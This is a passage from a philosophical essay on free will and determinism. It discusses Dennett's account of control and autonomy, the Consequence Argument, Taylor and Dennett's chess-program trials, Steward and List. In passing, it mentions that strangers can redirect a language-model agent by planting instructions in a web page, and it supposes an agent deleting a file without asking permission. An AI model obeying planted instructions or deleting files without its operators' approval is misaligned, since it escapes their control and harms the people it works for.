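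All this seems right, but an incompatibilist need not claim that the past controls anybody. Peter van Inwagen, who wrote a critical study of *Elbow Room* (now a chapter of *Thinking about Free Will*), is best known for the consequence argument, which does not depend on that claim. In *An Essay on Free Will* (1983), he argued that if determinism is true, our acts are consequences of the laws of nature and events in the remote past. Neither the laws nor what happened before we were born is up to us, so their consequences, including our present acts, are not up to us either.

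Dennett's point about feedback does not weaken van Inwagen's argument, and it even supports one of its premises. The past cannot adjust what it does to us because no signal from us can reach it. For the same reason, we cannot do anything about the past, and this is the only one of the two claims that van Inwagen needs.

Dennett replied to the argument itself in a later book, *Freedom Evolves* (2003), with a comparison that Vallicella quotes in *Dennett on the Consequence Argument Against Compatibilism*. Suppose every mammal has a mammal for a mother. Then if there has ever been one mammal, there must have been infinitely many. But there have been only finitely many, so there cannot have been any. This argument is obviously wrong, because mammals exist. They emerged gradually from creatures that were not mammals, and there need not have been a clear first one. Dennett thought choices become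 "up to me" in a similar way. On his view, my choice now is up to me because it grew out of recent choices that were up to me, and these grew out of earlier ones, going back far enough to make up a self but not forever.

The comparison with mammals is a good answer to someone who thinks that every free choice needs an earlier free choice, without end. It may not answer van Inwagen. His argument goes directly from the remote past and the laws of nature to the present act, without having to trace a person's earlier choices. It uses the principle that whatever follows from things that are not up to us is not up to us. Dennett has to reject this principle, but the mammals show only that a similar principle about ancestry is false. Philosophy Now's *Free Will and Determinism* describes the two philosophers as opponents who each argue from premises they already find plausible. Their disagreement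 may depend on whether we are more confident of van Inwagen's principle or of the everyday belief that some choices are up to us.

A different objection is that causes can excuse people even if no controller is involved. The philosopher Martha Klein, whose view Russell discusses, gives the example of someone whose desires change because of a brain tumour. The tumour has no plans for him and receives no feedback, yet we hesitate to blame him. Klein thinks this is because he is not responsible for the source of his decisions, and she points out that nobody is responsible for their genes or upbringing either. Dennett replied that the tumour is frightening because it may make the person insensitive to reasons, which determinism by itself does not do. Russell does not think this fully meets the worry, because if determinism is true, how a person exercises her capacity for self-control on a given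 occasion still depends on factors she could not control.

In Tufts Now's *Do We Deserve Our Punishments—and Our Rewards?* (2021), a conversation with Dennett, the philosopher Gregg Caruso argues that no one truly deserves blame or praise, because luck makes us the people we are and affects the circumstances in which we act. Neither he nor Klein has to treat the past as a puppeteer. Dennett's argument works against the fear that determinism makes us puppets, but it does not refute other reasons for doubting free will. Hypnotists and designers are a separate problem because, unlike the past, they have wants and may well receive feedback.

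### From remote control to autonomy

A hobbyist who flies a model plane by radio controls it from the ground. Dennett calls a system autonomous when the control is local, meaning that the system itself does what a remote operator would otherwise have to do. Autonomy in this sense depends on who or what closes the feedback loop, and a deterministic machine can have it.

Dennett's example of a space probe shows why engineers would give up remote control of something so expensive. As the probe travels away from Earth, signals between them take longer to arrive. A radio signal takes about 3 to 22 minutes to reach Mars, depending on the planets' positions. If a lander starts to tip over, the controllers on Earth will learn of it only after it has hit the ground.

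Delay can also turn a good correction into a bad one. The rudder from the first section, which removed half of the error at each step, kept a vehicle about 20 m off its line in a steady crosswind. Suppose the same rudder now has to act on measurements that are three steps old:

e(t+1) = e(t) − 0.5e(t−3) + 10

The vehicle drifts to 45 m on one side before the corrections take hold. The corrections then last too long and carry it to 10 m on the other side. The next swings reach about 56 m and 22 m, and they keep growing. The rudder and the rule both work as intended, and either a gentler correction or a shorter delay would restore control. Moving the controller on board removes most of the delay. An onboard controller is almost the only option for a probe sent to another star, because even the nearest is more than four light-years away and the probe would have to wait over eight years for an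 answer to a question. A study published by NASA concludes that interstellar missions would need high levels of automation.

Dennett and the philosopher Keith Frankish devised a thought experiment about a drone to show how far this transfer could go. A drone has many of what Dennett calls degrees of freedom, which are ways it can vary that something has to control. At the start, a human pilot on the ground controls them all through a screen and a set of levers. Engineers then transfer her work to onboard programs step by step, until she has nothing left to do. They might begin with a program that keeps the drone level and add one that flies it to a chosen place. Later programs could recognise what the camera sees, decide which of several tasks is most urgent, and work out when a task is no longer worth the fuel.

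Control did not disappear at any step, and the engineers never had to add a mysterious ingredient. If the pilot was in control at the start, the drone seems to be in control of itself at the end. The obvious objection is that a series of small steps can still lead from one kind of thing to another, as Dennett's own example of the mammals illustrates. The pilot also had a life outside her job, wanted to do the job well, and could have resigned on moral grounds, and a list of piloting tasks need not include any of that. The experiment is most convincing as an argument about control. It supports a conclusion about free will only if the engineers also transfer whatever made the pilot more than a set of skills.

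The finished drone's work is spread over many programs, and no single one does what the pilot did. Dennett thought the same was true of people. In a reply to critics, he rejects the picture of a self trapped in a control room in the brain, cut off from the events that produce its choices. On his view, many processes, spread over the brain and over time, carry out a rational choice, and these processes make up the person.

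### The wasp and the human being

A drone that flies itself could still be rigid, and Dennett's favourite example of rigidity was a digger wasp of the genus *Sphex*. The female paralyses a cricket, drags it to her burrow and leaves it at the entrance while she goes inside, apparently to inspect the burrow, before she comes out and pulls the cricket in. The French entomologist Jean-Henri Fabre moved the cricket a short distance away while a wasp was inside. When she came out, she dragged it back to the entrance and went in to check again. He did this forty times, and each time she repeated the inspection. Her behaviour had looked intelligent, but the interference makes it seem a fixed routine that she cannot notice.

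In *Elbow Room*, Dennett used the wasp to illustrate one of the fears he wanted to dispel, that if determinism is true, human beings may be only more complicated wasps. He answered that the added complexity is decisive, because a person can notice that she is repeating herself and stop.

In "The Sphex Story" (2013), the philosopher Fred Keijzer traced how writers on the mind had repeated the Sphex anecdote while leaving out evidence against it. Fabre himself had reported that wasps from another colony gave up the inspection after two or three repetitions and dragged the cricket straight in. This suggests that some of the insects Dennett used to illustrate inflexibility are a little flexible. That weakens the wasp as an example of mindless routine, but it does little harm to a theory on which control comes in degrees.

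In *Did HAL Commit Murder?*, Dennett (1996) considers Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer that played the world champion Garry Kasparov that year. Deep Blue monitored its own search to some extent, since it avoided exploring the same branch twice. But its designers had built this in as a fixed policy, and the machine had no flexible control over it. Dennett thought that to get out of ruts and dead ends in general, it would need beliefs about its own beliefs and desires about its own desires. He considered the ability to have such beliefs and desires necessary for moral responsibility.

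This may only move the problem up a level, because the process that monitors a routine may be another routine. Someone who notices that she always loses her temper with her brother may never notice the habits of thought she uses to examine herself. As Russell explains, Dennett admitted that nobody can be completely self-made but denied that we need to be. We want to be hard to manipulate and quick to spot trouble, and both come in degrees.

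Other people are a large part of that trouble. Dennett accepts the writer Sam Harris's remark that a puppet is free as long as he loves his strings, but adds that anyone who loves his strings will want to keep them away from people who would turn him into a puppet. To do this, he needs to keep his thinking private. If a seller knows the highest price a buyer will pay, she can make him pay it. Dennett thinks philosophers have inflated this sensible wish for privacy into a desire for absolute unpredictability, which free will does not require. The buyer only needs to keep the seller from predicting him in time to take advantage. A deterministic chess engine cannot do even this against an opponent who has a copy of it, because he can run the copy beforehand and learn its replies.

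Human beings also have far more to control than a drone does. In an interview with Tufts Now (2020), Dennett says that a person has millions of degrees of freedom, because she can move her arms and legs and also think about anything, including the distant past and future. He adds that no algorithm controls them all, unlike in traditional artificial intelligence, where a controller at the top assigns tasks. This may describe brains correctly, but it gives no reason why a machine could not divide control among its parts in the same way.

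If control comes in degrees, it is not obvious why freedom should belong only to humans, yet Reason's *Pulling Our Own Strings* quotes Dennett as writing in *Freedom Evolves* that human freedom is real and "found in only one species, us". The abstract of a talk he gave, which CMU Humanists published for *Carl Sagan Fest, featuring Daniel Dennett* (2018), contains part of an answer. He describes moral responsibility as a status that cultures have developed and maintain, like money or ownership, and says that society calls on us to control the many degrees of freedom we have. A status can have a sharp boundary even if the abilities behind it do not, just as a country may set a voting age although people mature gradually. On this account, whether a machine could be responsible depends partly on its self-control and partly on whether a society would have good reason to give it that status.

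### The verdict on the six cases

| Case | What it controls | Self-control |
|---|---|---|
| Rifle bullet | Nothing | None |
| Thermostat | Room temperature, within the furnace's range | None |
| Homing missile | Its own flight | Local steering towards one fixed goal |
| Chess engine | Its moves and, against weaker players, usually the result | Monitors its search by fixed rules |
| Language-model agent | The steps of its task | Can revise its plans, but easy to inspect and redirect |
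| Human adult | Her body and much of her thinking | Extensive, though never complete |

The language-model agent is the hardest to place. It can write out a plan, learn from an error message that the plan is failing and try another, which is more flexible than Deep Blue's way of avoiding repeated branches. But it has little of the privacy that Dennett thought a free agent must protect. Its operators can usually read its notes, and can restart it from the same point as often as they like to see what it will do. A stranger may be able to redirect it by planting instructions in a web page it reads. On Dennett's view, these weaknesses count against its autonomy far more than the fact that it is a machine, and engineers could reduce some of them.

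## Whether a deterministic chess program could have moved otherwise

A deterministic chess engine's program, settings and position fix its move before the search begins. If freedom requires the ability to do otherwise, the engine seems to have no freedom, and neither do people if determinism is true. Several compatibilists reply that "could have done otherwise" is often true of deterministic things, and they often use chess programs to explain how.

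### Options in a program and in a rock

David McAllester argued on the blog Computational Complexity that a chess program has options, and he counted every legal move as one. He compared a person who says "I haven't decided yet" to a chess computer that has not finished its calculation. A reader replied that a thrown rock would then have options too. The reader had a point, since McAllester's definition does not depend on what happens inside the thing that has the options.

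The natural answer is that the engine represents the moves it compares, while the rock does not represent any of its possible paths, such as landing in the pond instead of on the grass. But this answer changes McAllester's definition by making what the engine can do depend on its program as well as on the rules of chess. The change seems to be an improvement. Castling, for example, is a special move in which the king goes two squares towards a rook and the rook jumps over it. If a programmer forgot to write a routine for castling, the rules would still allow the program to castle, but it would be odd to say that the program could do so.

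McCarthy (2002), in *Simple Deterministic Free Will*, defined this kind of free will by a system's internal process. A system has it if one part works out the available actions and their consequences, and another part then performs the action whose consequences it prefers. In his smallest example, "greedy John" can choose between an action that would leave him with $2 million and one that would leave him with $1 million, and he prefers to be richer. The actions and their results do not determine what John will do until his preference is added, and then he takes the $2 million. McCarthy thought that the feeling of free will arises because we can observe the first stage in ourselves, when we see the alternatives but have not yet chosen.

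This test excludes most behaviour, including much of ours. An animal that blinks when something flies at its eye is only reacting, but one that weighs the risk of scratching its eye before it enters a thicket is using free will in McCarthy's sense. Practice often replaces such weighing with a quick reaction. A noughts-and-crosses program that chooses by comparing moves has free will in this sense, while one that looks up each position in a table does not, even if they play exactly the same moves.

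Behaviour can still be evidence of what happens inside. McCarthy proposed an experiment in which an ape moves a lever left or right to push a prize off a shelf. The prize bounces off six baffles, each set one of two ways, and lands either with the ape or with a rival. The baffles have 64 possible settings. If the ape practised on 32 of them and then got the other 32 right without further trial and error, McCarthy thought we could reasonably conclude that it was predicting the bounces.

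He also conjectured that any successful program for the full game of chess must have this kind of free will. Leela with its search switched off makes the conjecture less certain, because it would have such free will only if its network compares continuations internally.

McCarthy explains how a deterministic machine can use a list of alternatives. An incompatibilist can accept this explanation and still say that only one of the alternatives was really possible.

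### Austin's putt

The philosopher J. L. Austin described missing a very short putt and being sure that he could have holed it. He was talking about "conditions as they precisely were", so he did not mean that he would have holed it in different conditions. Nor did he mean that he would have holed it if he had tried, because he did try. He added that further experiments might confirm his belief that he could have holed it that time.

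Taylor and Dennett (2010) argue in *Who's Still Afraid of Determinism?* that Austin's remarks are in tension with each other. (This is Christopher Taylor, not the Richard Taylor who criticised Wiener.) They analyse "could" in terms of possible worlds, which are complete ways the universe might be. On their account, Austin could have holed the putt if he holes it in at least one world in a given set, so the answer depends on which worlds the set includes.

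On the narrow reading, the set contains only worlds that have our laws and exactly match the actual world just before the putt. If determinism is true, the actual world is the only member, and Austin misses. On the broad reading, the set also contains worlds that differ slightly, perhaps in the wind or the tension of a muscle, and Austin may well hole the putt in some of them. But the set must not be so broad that it includes distant worlds in which years of lessons had made him a champion. Such worlds would exist even if Austin were a hopeless golfer, so they are irrelevant to whether he could have holed this putt.

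Taylor and Dennett favour the broad reading because it fits the way we find out what people can do. *Who's Still Afraid of Determinism?* (Philosophical Disquisitions, 2010) explains that Austin's further experiments would be pointless on the narrow reading. If he putted ten more balls, the conditions would differ a little each time, so the results would have no bearing on the original putt. Dennett made a similar point about cars in a reply to Sam Harris that Miessler (2014) quotes. A car travelling at 60 miles an hour can also do 80, but not in precisely the same conditions, because the driver has to press harder on the accelerator.

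This is a good account of what we mean when we say that a car can do 80. But somebody has to press the accelerator, and incompatibilists ask whether the driver could have pressed it harder. One reader of the blog objected that the broad reading is like saying the golfer could have made the shot if the grass had been at a different angle. No incompatibilist denies that different conditions can produce different results. Taylor and Dennett therefore have to show that the broad reading captures the sense of "could" that matters for freedom, as well as the one we use in testing equipment.

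### Two programs and a long series of games

Taylor and Dennett's main example is a computer on which two chess programs play each other repeatedly. If the programs always started in the same state, they would repeat one game forever, and an observer would learn little about them. To vary the games, the programs use a pseudo-random number generator, which produces random-looking digits from a starting number called the seed. Information Philosopher's *Who’s Afraid of Indeterminism?* quotes their observation that restarting the computer produces exactly the same varied series of games. The series is therefore deterministic, but its games differ, and the differences show what each program can do.

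Suppose programs A and B have each reached a position where castling is legal, and each has moved a knight instead. Could either have castled? Running the same position ten times with the same seed produces ten knight moves from each program. So we try ten slight variations, using a different seed in four, changing the thinking time a little in three, and moving a pawn at the edge of the board in three.

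| Trial | A castles | B castles |
|---|---|---|
| Same position and seed, ten runs | 0 | 0 |
| Ten slight variations | 4 | 0 |

On the broad reading, A could have castled, because it castles in several situations very similar to its own. The result for B is less conclusive, because a program that castled in a tenth of such situations would still not castle once in ten independent trials about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35). It would take 29 trials to bring that chance below 5%. Reading the code is quicker, and it shows that B has no castling routine. No change of seed or thinking time will make B castle, so B could not have castled in any useful sense, even though it was playing under the same rules as A.

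On the narrow reading, neither program could have castled, so that reading leaves out this difference, which matters to anyone choosing between the programs or trying to improve them. But the broad reading captures the difference only because we hold the code fixed while varying the seed. If we also counted worlds in which someone had added a castling routine, B could have castled too, just as a hopeless golfer could have holed the putt after years of lessons. It seems right to hold the code fixed, since we are asking about this program. With people it is less clear what to hold fixed. If a man loses his temper, we can ask what he would have done after a better night's sleep, or with a calmer temperament, and it is not obvious which of these would change only his circumstances and which would make him a different man.

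True randomness, which some people think would make the difference, would give program A alternatives on the narrow reading as well. Information Philosopher points out that a computer that took its random numbers from a Geiger counter, which detects radioactive decay, need not play the same series after a restart. Program A could then castle in one run and not in another, even if conditions were exactly alike before the decay. But it would castle about as often as before and play no better, and B would still have no castling routine. Taylor and Dennett conclude that indeterminism adds no worthwhile opportunities or abilities. An incompatibilist can agree that a Geiger counter is not enough for freedom and still hold that freedom requires some form of indeterminism.

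Taylor and Dennett also use the distinction between sufficient and necessary conditions to argue that determinism leaves room for credit and blame. If determinism is true, the state of the universe just after the Big Bang was sufficient for John F. Kennedy's assassination in 1963. But it was not necessary, because Kennedy could have been shot even if some distant particle had started out elsewhere. When we ask who or what caused his death, they argue, we usually want to know what it depended on, and "Lee Harvey Oswald fired his gun" is a much better answer than an enormous description of the early universe. A commenter on Philosophical Disquisitions noted that Oswald's shot was not necessary either, since somebody else might have killed Kennedy. The blogger agreed, and replied that what counts as necessary depends on how wide a range of possible worlds we consider.

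The same reasoning helps explain the results of a chess match. If program A wins 700 games out of 1,000, the random seed and the two programs determine every win. A would still win about 700 games with a different seed, but not with a worse evaluation function. A's evaluation function therefore deserves some of the credit for the wins, even though A's programmers deserve credit for the function.

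### "Would have if it had chosen to"

On an older compatibilist analysis, which G. E. Moore suggested in 1912, a person could have done something if she would have done it had she chosen to. This analysis is compatible with determinism because it concerns what would have followed from a different choice. In a minimax engine, the closest thing to choosing a move is assigning it the highest value in the search. Program A would have castled if its search had assigned castling the highest value, so on this analysis it could have castled. Program B could not have, because it has no routine to carry out the move.

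A third program, C, has a castling routine but also a line of code that always gives castling the lowest possible value. C would castle if castling ever had the highest value, so on Moore's analysis it could have castled, like A. In our ten variations, C never castles when it has another legal move, so the broad reading groups it with B.

The philosopher Keith Lehrer raised this problem with a human example. A man is offered a bowl of sweets, but he has a pathological aversion to the red ones and cannot bring himself to choose one. If he did choose a red sweet, he would take it, because nothing physically prevents him. Yet it seems he could not have taken one. To handle this case, Moore's analysis would also have to require that the man could have chosen differently. But if that means he would have chosen differently had he chosen to, we must then ask whether he could have made that earlier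 choice, and so on without end.

Austin describes trying to hole a putt and missing. If "could have" means "would have if he had tried", then he could not have holed it, since he did try. But good golfers sometimes miss putts they are able to make. So a person can have an ability without meeting a condition of this kind, whereas Lehrer's man meets Moore's condition but lacks the ability.

### Abilities as dispositions

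More recently, Michael Smith, Michael Fara and Kadri Vihvelin have defended compatibilism by treating abilities as dispositions, or something close to them. A glass is fragile even if nobody ever drops it, because its fragility depends on how it is made, and nobody thinks determinism would make all glasses unbreakable. Similarly, a sleeping pianist can still play the piano, and program A can still castle while it is moving a knight.

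Philosophers already knew that simple conditionals do not capture dispositions. A glass packed in foam is still fragile, although it would not break if someone dropped it. In another standard example, a glass is fragile but would not break if struck, because a sorcerer would harden it the moment anything hit it. Similarly, suppose a supervisory program will delete A's castling routine as soon as castling gets the highest score. A still has the routine, but it would not castle if it chose to. Vihvelin's account handles such cases by asking what would happen if the agent chose to act and kept the internal features on which the ability depends. If A chose to castle and kept its routine, it would castle.

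This is better than Moore's analysis, and it also handles the putt, since a disposition need not show itself on every occasion. It does less well with Lehrer's man and the bowl of sweets. Fara holds that someone is able to do a thing if he is disposed to do it when he tries, and the man may have that disposition even though he cannot bring himself to try. Smith considers what the agent would do across a range of similar situations, which resembles the test with ten variations. If the man refuses the red sweets in all of them, Smith can say that he lacked the capacity to take one, and Program C would fail in the same way.

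Incompatibilists can raise the harder objection that determinism, even if it leaves our dispositions alone, takes away our opportunities to use them differently than we do. A pianist on a desert island without a piano, for example, still has the ability to play but no opportunity. The state of program A's memory at move 12 may be like the missing piano, or it may only explain why A used one of its abilities and not another. The dispositional account does not settle this by itself. The best-known argument that determinism takes away our opportunities is the Consequence Argument.

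### The Consequence Argument and the power to cause

Van Inwagen argues that under determinism our acts follow from the laws of nature and the remote past, neither of which is up to us. His argument does not depend on the simpler idea that it was already true last week what the engine would play today. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that truth is not the same as necessity, so it is a fallacy to infer that someone must do a thing because it is true that she will.

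Taylor and Dennett object to the argument's logic. In their version, the argument relies on the rule that if someone has the power to cause one thing, and that thing cannot happen without a second, then she also has the power to cause the second. Suppose determinism implies that a golfer misses a putt. If she had the power to hole it, then by this rule she would also have the power to make either the laws of nature or the description of the past false. That is absurd, so according to the argument, she never had the power to hole the putt.

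They reply by defining the power to cause an outcome. A person has this power if there is a world close to the actual one in which she performs some action and the outcome occurs, and if in every world similar to that one the outcome occurs only when she performs the action. The rule fails on this definition, as a chess program illustrates. Program A has the power to bring about castling, because in nearby worlds its side castles, and does so only when A issues the command. Castling requires a rook to be in its corner already, so the rule implies that A also has the power to cause the rook to have been there before the move. But the rook is there in nearby worlds whether or not A castles, so its position before the move does not depend on anything A does.

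The rule is plainly bad, but the argument may not need it. Gustafsson (2020), in *Dennett and Taylor's Alleged Refutation of the Consequence Argument*, replaces it with a weaker rule. Suppose someone can do something such that, if she did it, P would be true, and suppose P logically implies Q. Then she can do something such that, if she did it, Q would be true. Applied to the rook, this rule implies only that A can do something such that, if A did it, a rook would have been in the corner. That is correct, but it does not mean that A has any power over where the rook was.

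Gustafsson needs one more rule. Suppose that someone can do something such that, if she did it, either of two statements would be true, and that nobody can do anything such that the first might then be true. Then someone can do something such that the second would be true. He also uses two premises about what is fixed. Nobody can do anything such that, if they did it, the remote past might have been different, and nobody can do anything such that a law of nature would then be false. If we treat program A as an agent with powers, the argument about its failure to castle runs as follows:

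1. The remote past and the laws together entail that A does not castle. (This is what determinism implies.)
2. So if A castles, either the actual description of the past is false or one of the laws is.
3. Suppose that A can do something such that, if A did it, A would castle.
4. By the weaker rule, A can do something such that, if A did it, either the description of the past or a law would be false.
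5. Nobody can do anything such that the description of the past might then be false.
6. So by Gustafsson's other rule, someone can do something such that a law would then be false.
7. But nobody can do that, so the supposition in step 3 was wrong.

Gustafsson's repair works against the objection as Taylor and Dennett first stated it, because neither rule gives anyone a new power. He can also accept their definition of the power to cause. According to Gustafsson, John Martin Fischer instead tried to keep the original rule by using a weaker notion of causal power, and Dennett answered that this might save the argument only for a purely theoretical notion that is not the one we care about.

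Taylor and Dennett wrote a rebuttal to Gustafsson, but *Analysis*, which had published his paper, did not publish it. They report in *Lovers of the Consequence argument*, a notice on Dennett's Tufts University page, that the journal would not consider the rebuttal because there was no reasonable way to anonymize it.

Compatibilists can still reply by rejecting one of the premises about what is fixed. If A had castled at move 12, a programmer would expect the generator to have produced a different number. That number depended on the seed, which may have come from the computer's clock, and the clock's reading had causes too. If the differences continue back without any law being broken, the remote past must have been different, contrary to the premise about the past. If they stop somewhere, a law must have failed there, contrary to the premise about the laws. David Lewis, a compatibilist, accepted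 the second option. He thought that if he had acted otherwise, some law would have been broken, though not by him or his act.

Both options are uncomfortable, but neither gives anyone the absurd power to change the past. Gustafsson defends the premise about the past on the grounds that we normally hold the remote past fixed when we ask what would have happened. This seems true of ordinary conversation, but it may not settle what someone was able to do. The dispute has now moved to that question from the logic that Taylor and Dennett attacked.

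Gustafsson (2023), in *Dennett's prime-mammal objection to the consequence argument*, also rejects Dennett's comparison with the mammals. Unlike the Consequence Argument, the argument against mammals is a sorites, which reaches a false conclusion through many small steps that each look harmless.

If the world is not deterministic, the Consequence Argument does not apply directly to a chess program, even though the program is deterministic in the programmer's sense. The laws of nature would then leave a small chance that a stray particle flips a bit in the computer's memory and makes B issue a castling command. Nobody would take this to mean that B was able to castle, so the fact that something might have happened is not enough for an ability.

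### Steward on "could", "would" and "might"

In *Determinism and Inevitability*, Steward (2006) bases her objection to Dennett on this distinction. She begins with his argument in *Freedom Evolves* that determinism does not make everything inevitable. He illustrates it with John Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid switch on and off by a single rule. At each step, a cell stays as it is if exactly two of its eight neighbours are on, turns on or stays on if exactly three are, and is otherwise off. Some patterns of cells travel across the grid, some destroy others, and some can repair themselves after a collision. Dennett argued that such patterns avoid harm in a deterministic world, and that whatever they avoid is avoidable and therefore not inevitable.

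Steward replies that on one reading the conclusion is too weak to threaten incompatibilism. If an engine escapes a checkmate, then a checkmate that never happened was avoidable. Incompatibilists can accept this, because they need only claim that whatever does happen under determinism is inevitable. To get a stronger conclusion, Dennett has to add that the checkmate could have happened. He can add this only on the broad reading of "could", so the stronger conclusion holds only on that reading too. On the narrow reading the engine's escape was still inevitable, and Steward sees no reason why the origin of the word "inevitable" should stop us from using it that way.

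Her deeper objection is that what happens in other worlds cannot explain "could" on either reading. Suppose a duck quacked as Austin putted, and someone says he could have holed the putt if the duck had been quiet. We imagine worlds like ours in which the duck is quiet. If Austin holes the putt in all of them, he would have holed it. If he holes it in most, he probably would have, and if he holes it in some, he might have. None of these results means that he had the skill to hole it, since even someone who cannot play golf might hole a putt by luck. We could ask instead whether he *could* have holed it in those other worlds, but we would need more worlds to answer that.

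Steward concludes that when we say Austin "could" have holed the putt, in this sense, we mean that he actually had a certain ability at the time. We judge whether he had it from his skill, his form that day, the length of the putt and the wind. Other possible worlds matter only indirectly, by helping to specify which ability we mean.

On this account, A's castling in four of ten trials is good evidence of an ability, but the ability does not consist in those results. A program that picks legal moves at random might also castle in a few of the trials, and the results alone would not distinguish it from A. To tell the two apart, we would have to find out whether anything in the program leads it to castle when castling is a good move.

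Steward, who is not a compatibilist, thinks that if only one future is physically possible, many of our everyday claims about what could have happened are false. She takes this as a reason to doubt determinism. But her account of ability seems to give compatibilists a reply. If "Austin could have holed the putt" is a claim about his skill and the conditions on the green, it is not obvious why it would be false if only one future were physically possible, since his skill and the conditions would be the same.

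### Luther

Dennett's other reply does not depend on what "could" means. In *Elbow Room* he recalled Martin Luther, who refused to renounce his writings in 1521 and, by tradition, said, "Here I stand, I can do no other." Luther was claiming that his conscience made it impossible for him to recant, but he was not trying to avoid responsibility. Dennett thought we can praise or blame him without checking whether his claim was literally true. Dennett added that nobody could get him to torture an innocent person for a thousand dollars, and he thought he was no less responsible for refusing.

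The libertarian philosopher Robert Kane accepted that Luther could be responsible even if he had no alternative at that moment. But he thought this was only because Luther had helped form his character through earlier choices, at least some of them undetermined. If so, the example shows that a particular act can be free without alternatives, but not that a whole life can. Luther was also acting on his convictions, and we may be less willing to hold a person responsible if he cannot stop himself from being cruel.

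A chess engine can be unable to do otherwise for a simpler reason than Luther's. When its king is in check and only one move is legal, it has to play that move, however good or bad its evaluation function is. Luther, by contrast, could have recanted if he had seen good reason to. Dennett admired the fact that Luther's reasons left him no choice, and an account that drops the requirement of alternatives has to explain what acting for such reasons involves.

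### The verdict on the six cases

| Case | What could have gone differently, on the broad reading | Compares alternatives, as McCarthy requires |
|---|---|---|
| Rifle bullet | Its path, in another wind | No |
| Thermostat | Whether it turns on the furnace, at another temperature | No |
| Homing missile | Its turns, if the target had moved differently | No |
| Chess engine | Its move, if its routines and evaluation allow another | Yes, when it searches |
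| Language-model agent | Its next step, on another run | Sometimes |
| Human adult | Most of what she does deliberately | Often, though not in habits and reflexes |

The broad reading cannot be a complete account of ability, because it also covers the bullet and the rock, which would have landed somewhere else in a slightly different wind. McCarthy's requirement excludes both, along with the thermostat and the missile, because none of them compares possible actions. The two tests work best together, with McCarthy's used to decide whether a machine has options at all and the broad reading used to decide which moves are available to an engine that compares alternatives.

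The language-model agent suits Taylor and Dennett's experiment well. Such programs usually generate text using pseudo-random numbers, so an operator can restart the agent from the same point with ten different seeds and see whether it ever asks for permission before deleting a file. If it asks in four of the ten runs, then on the broad reading it could have asked on the occasion when it did not. Nobody can restart a person this way, so we judge what she could have done from her behaviour on similar occasions, much as Austin proposed for his putting.

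## List's view that a machine has free will only if agency explains it best

Christian List thinks free will requires more than the ability to compare possible actions. In the final version of "Can AI systems have free will?", completed in August 2025 for the journal *Synthese*, he argues that a system has free will if and only if it is an intentional agent, has alternative possibilities to choose from, and has causal control over its actions.

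An intentional agent acts on its beliefs, which represent how things are, and on its desires. For List, a desire can be a representation of a state to bring about or a ranking of such states. The agent has causal control if these beliefs and desires make the difference to what it does. To find out whether a system meets the three conditions, we ask whether we have good explanatory reasons to see it as meeting them. List says we should ask the same question about animals and people.

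### What makes the difference to a missile's flight

List explains "making the difference" with two counterfactuals, which are statements about what would happen in other circumstances. In his example, a committee member raises her arm because she intends to vote yes. She would not have raised it without that intention, and she would still have raised it if she had the same intention in slightly different circumstances.

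The same test works for a long-range missile's target setting. Suppose the crew enter the coordinates of a fuel depot and the missile flies there.

1. If the missile did not have the depot's coordinates, it would not fly to the depot.
2. If it had those coordinates in other similar circumstances, such as a different wind, it would still fly to the depot.

Both statements are true, so the setting makes the difference. The exact electrical state of the missile's memory does not, because if the memory had not been in that state, it would probably have been in a very similar one that stored the same coordinates, and the missile would still have flown to the depot. For the same reason, List thinks that the exact state of a person's neurons is too fine-grained to explain her vote. Giving people information or a motive usually works better for changing their behavior than interfering with their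 brains, much as a crew redirects a missile by changing its coordinates.

A thermostat's set point also passes the test, so the counterfactuals alone do not distinguish a free agent from a thermostat, and List does not claim that they do. He requires that the *system's own* beliefs and desires make the difference. A marksman's aim makes the difference to where a bullet goes, but the aim belongs to the marksman. The missile's coordinates, unlike the marksman's aim, are inside the system, but someone still has to show that they amount to a desire.

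### Two futures from one state

List disagrees with Dennett about Luther because he thinks free will requires the ability to do otherwise. He also accepts that a computer's circuits may be deterministic. He reconciles these claims by distinguishing levels of description.

At the lower level, we describe every operation in a computer's circuits. At the higher level, we describe only what the system represents, wants and does. Many lower-level states can realise the same higher-level state, meaning that they make no difference to the higher-level description. Suppose the exact states a1 and a2 both realise the higher-level state A, and the laws are deterministic:

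| Exact state now | Higher-level state now | Higher-level state next |
|---|---|---|
| a1 | A | B |
| a2 | A | C |

Only B can follow a1, and only C can follow a2. But given only that the system is in A, both B and C are possible. For example, a1 and a2 might be states of a chess program with the same position, aims and evaluation but different random seeds, where B is castling and C is moving a knight. In a March 2025 preprint, List concludes that our best higher-level account of a system may be indeterministic even though the underlying processes are deterministic.

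A tossed coin also passes this test. If we know only that someone flicked it into the air, it may land heads or tails, even if its exact speed and spin determine the result. The weather passes too, since many exact states of the atmosphere fit the same weather map and some lead to rain. List accepts this, since he says the point holds for any system we can describe at different levels.

The coin fails the agency condition. It has no beliefs or desires, so heads and tails are possible outcomes but not options for it. List observes that when we explain something as the act of an agent, we assume that the agent has several options, evaluates them against its goals, and picks one accordingly. A political scientist who explains why somebody voted for one party assumes that the voter could have chosen another. According to List, anyone who explains a system's behaviour in this way therefore already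 assumes that it has alternatives.

List adds that good explanations tend to be contrastive, as when we ask why a self-driving car drove through a junction instead of stopping. He is right, but we can also ask why it rained instead of snowing without concluding that the cloud had a choice. Whether a machine has free will must therefore depend mostly on whether we have good reason to explain it as an agent. If we do, we also have reason to accept that it has alternatives and, usually, that it controls its actions.

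### Why the thermostat and the chess computer fail

In the March preprint, List thinks we should attribute free will to a system only if treating it as a choice-making agent explains it better than not doing so. He thinks thermostats and chess computers both fail this requirement, although he admits that we can describe both as agents. We can say that a thermostat "believes" the room is too cold, "desires" a higher temperature and "chooses" to turn on the heating. A chess computer fits this language even better, because it considers the legal moves and plays the one that its objective function, the rule that encodes its goals, ranks highest.

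The thermostat is an easy case, since talk of beliefs adds nothing to the rule by which it switches the furnace on and off.

List offers a description of the chess computer in which each arrangement of the board is a state and a fixed rule assigns every state exactly one successor. This description mentions no goals or choices and amounts to a table with positions in one column and moves in the other. But chess has more than 10⁴⁰ possible positions. A machine that wrote out 500 million lines a second, about as fast as Stockfish can search, would need 2 × 10³¹ seconds to finish the table, or more than 40 trillion times the age of the universe.

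The obvious way to shorten the table is to replace it with the rule that, in each position, the computer plays whichever move has the highest value, but that rule brings the goals back into the explanation. List acknowledges this problem in a footnote, where he says one might argue that if we need the objective function to define the rule, we have not really eliminated the format of a choice.

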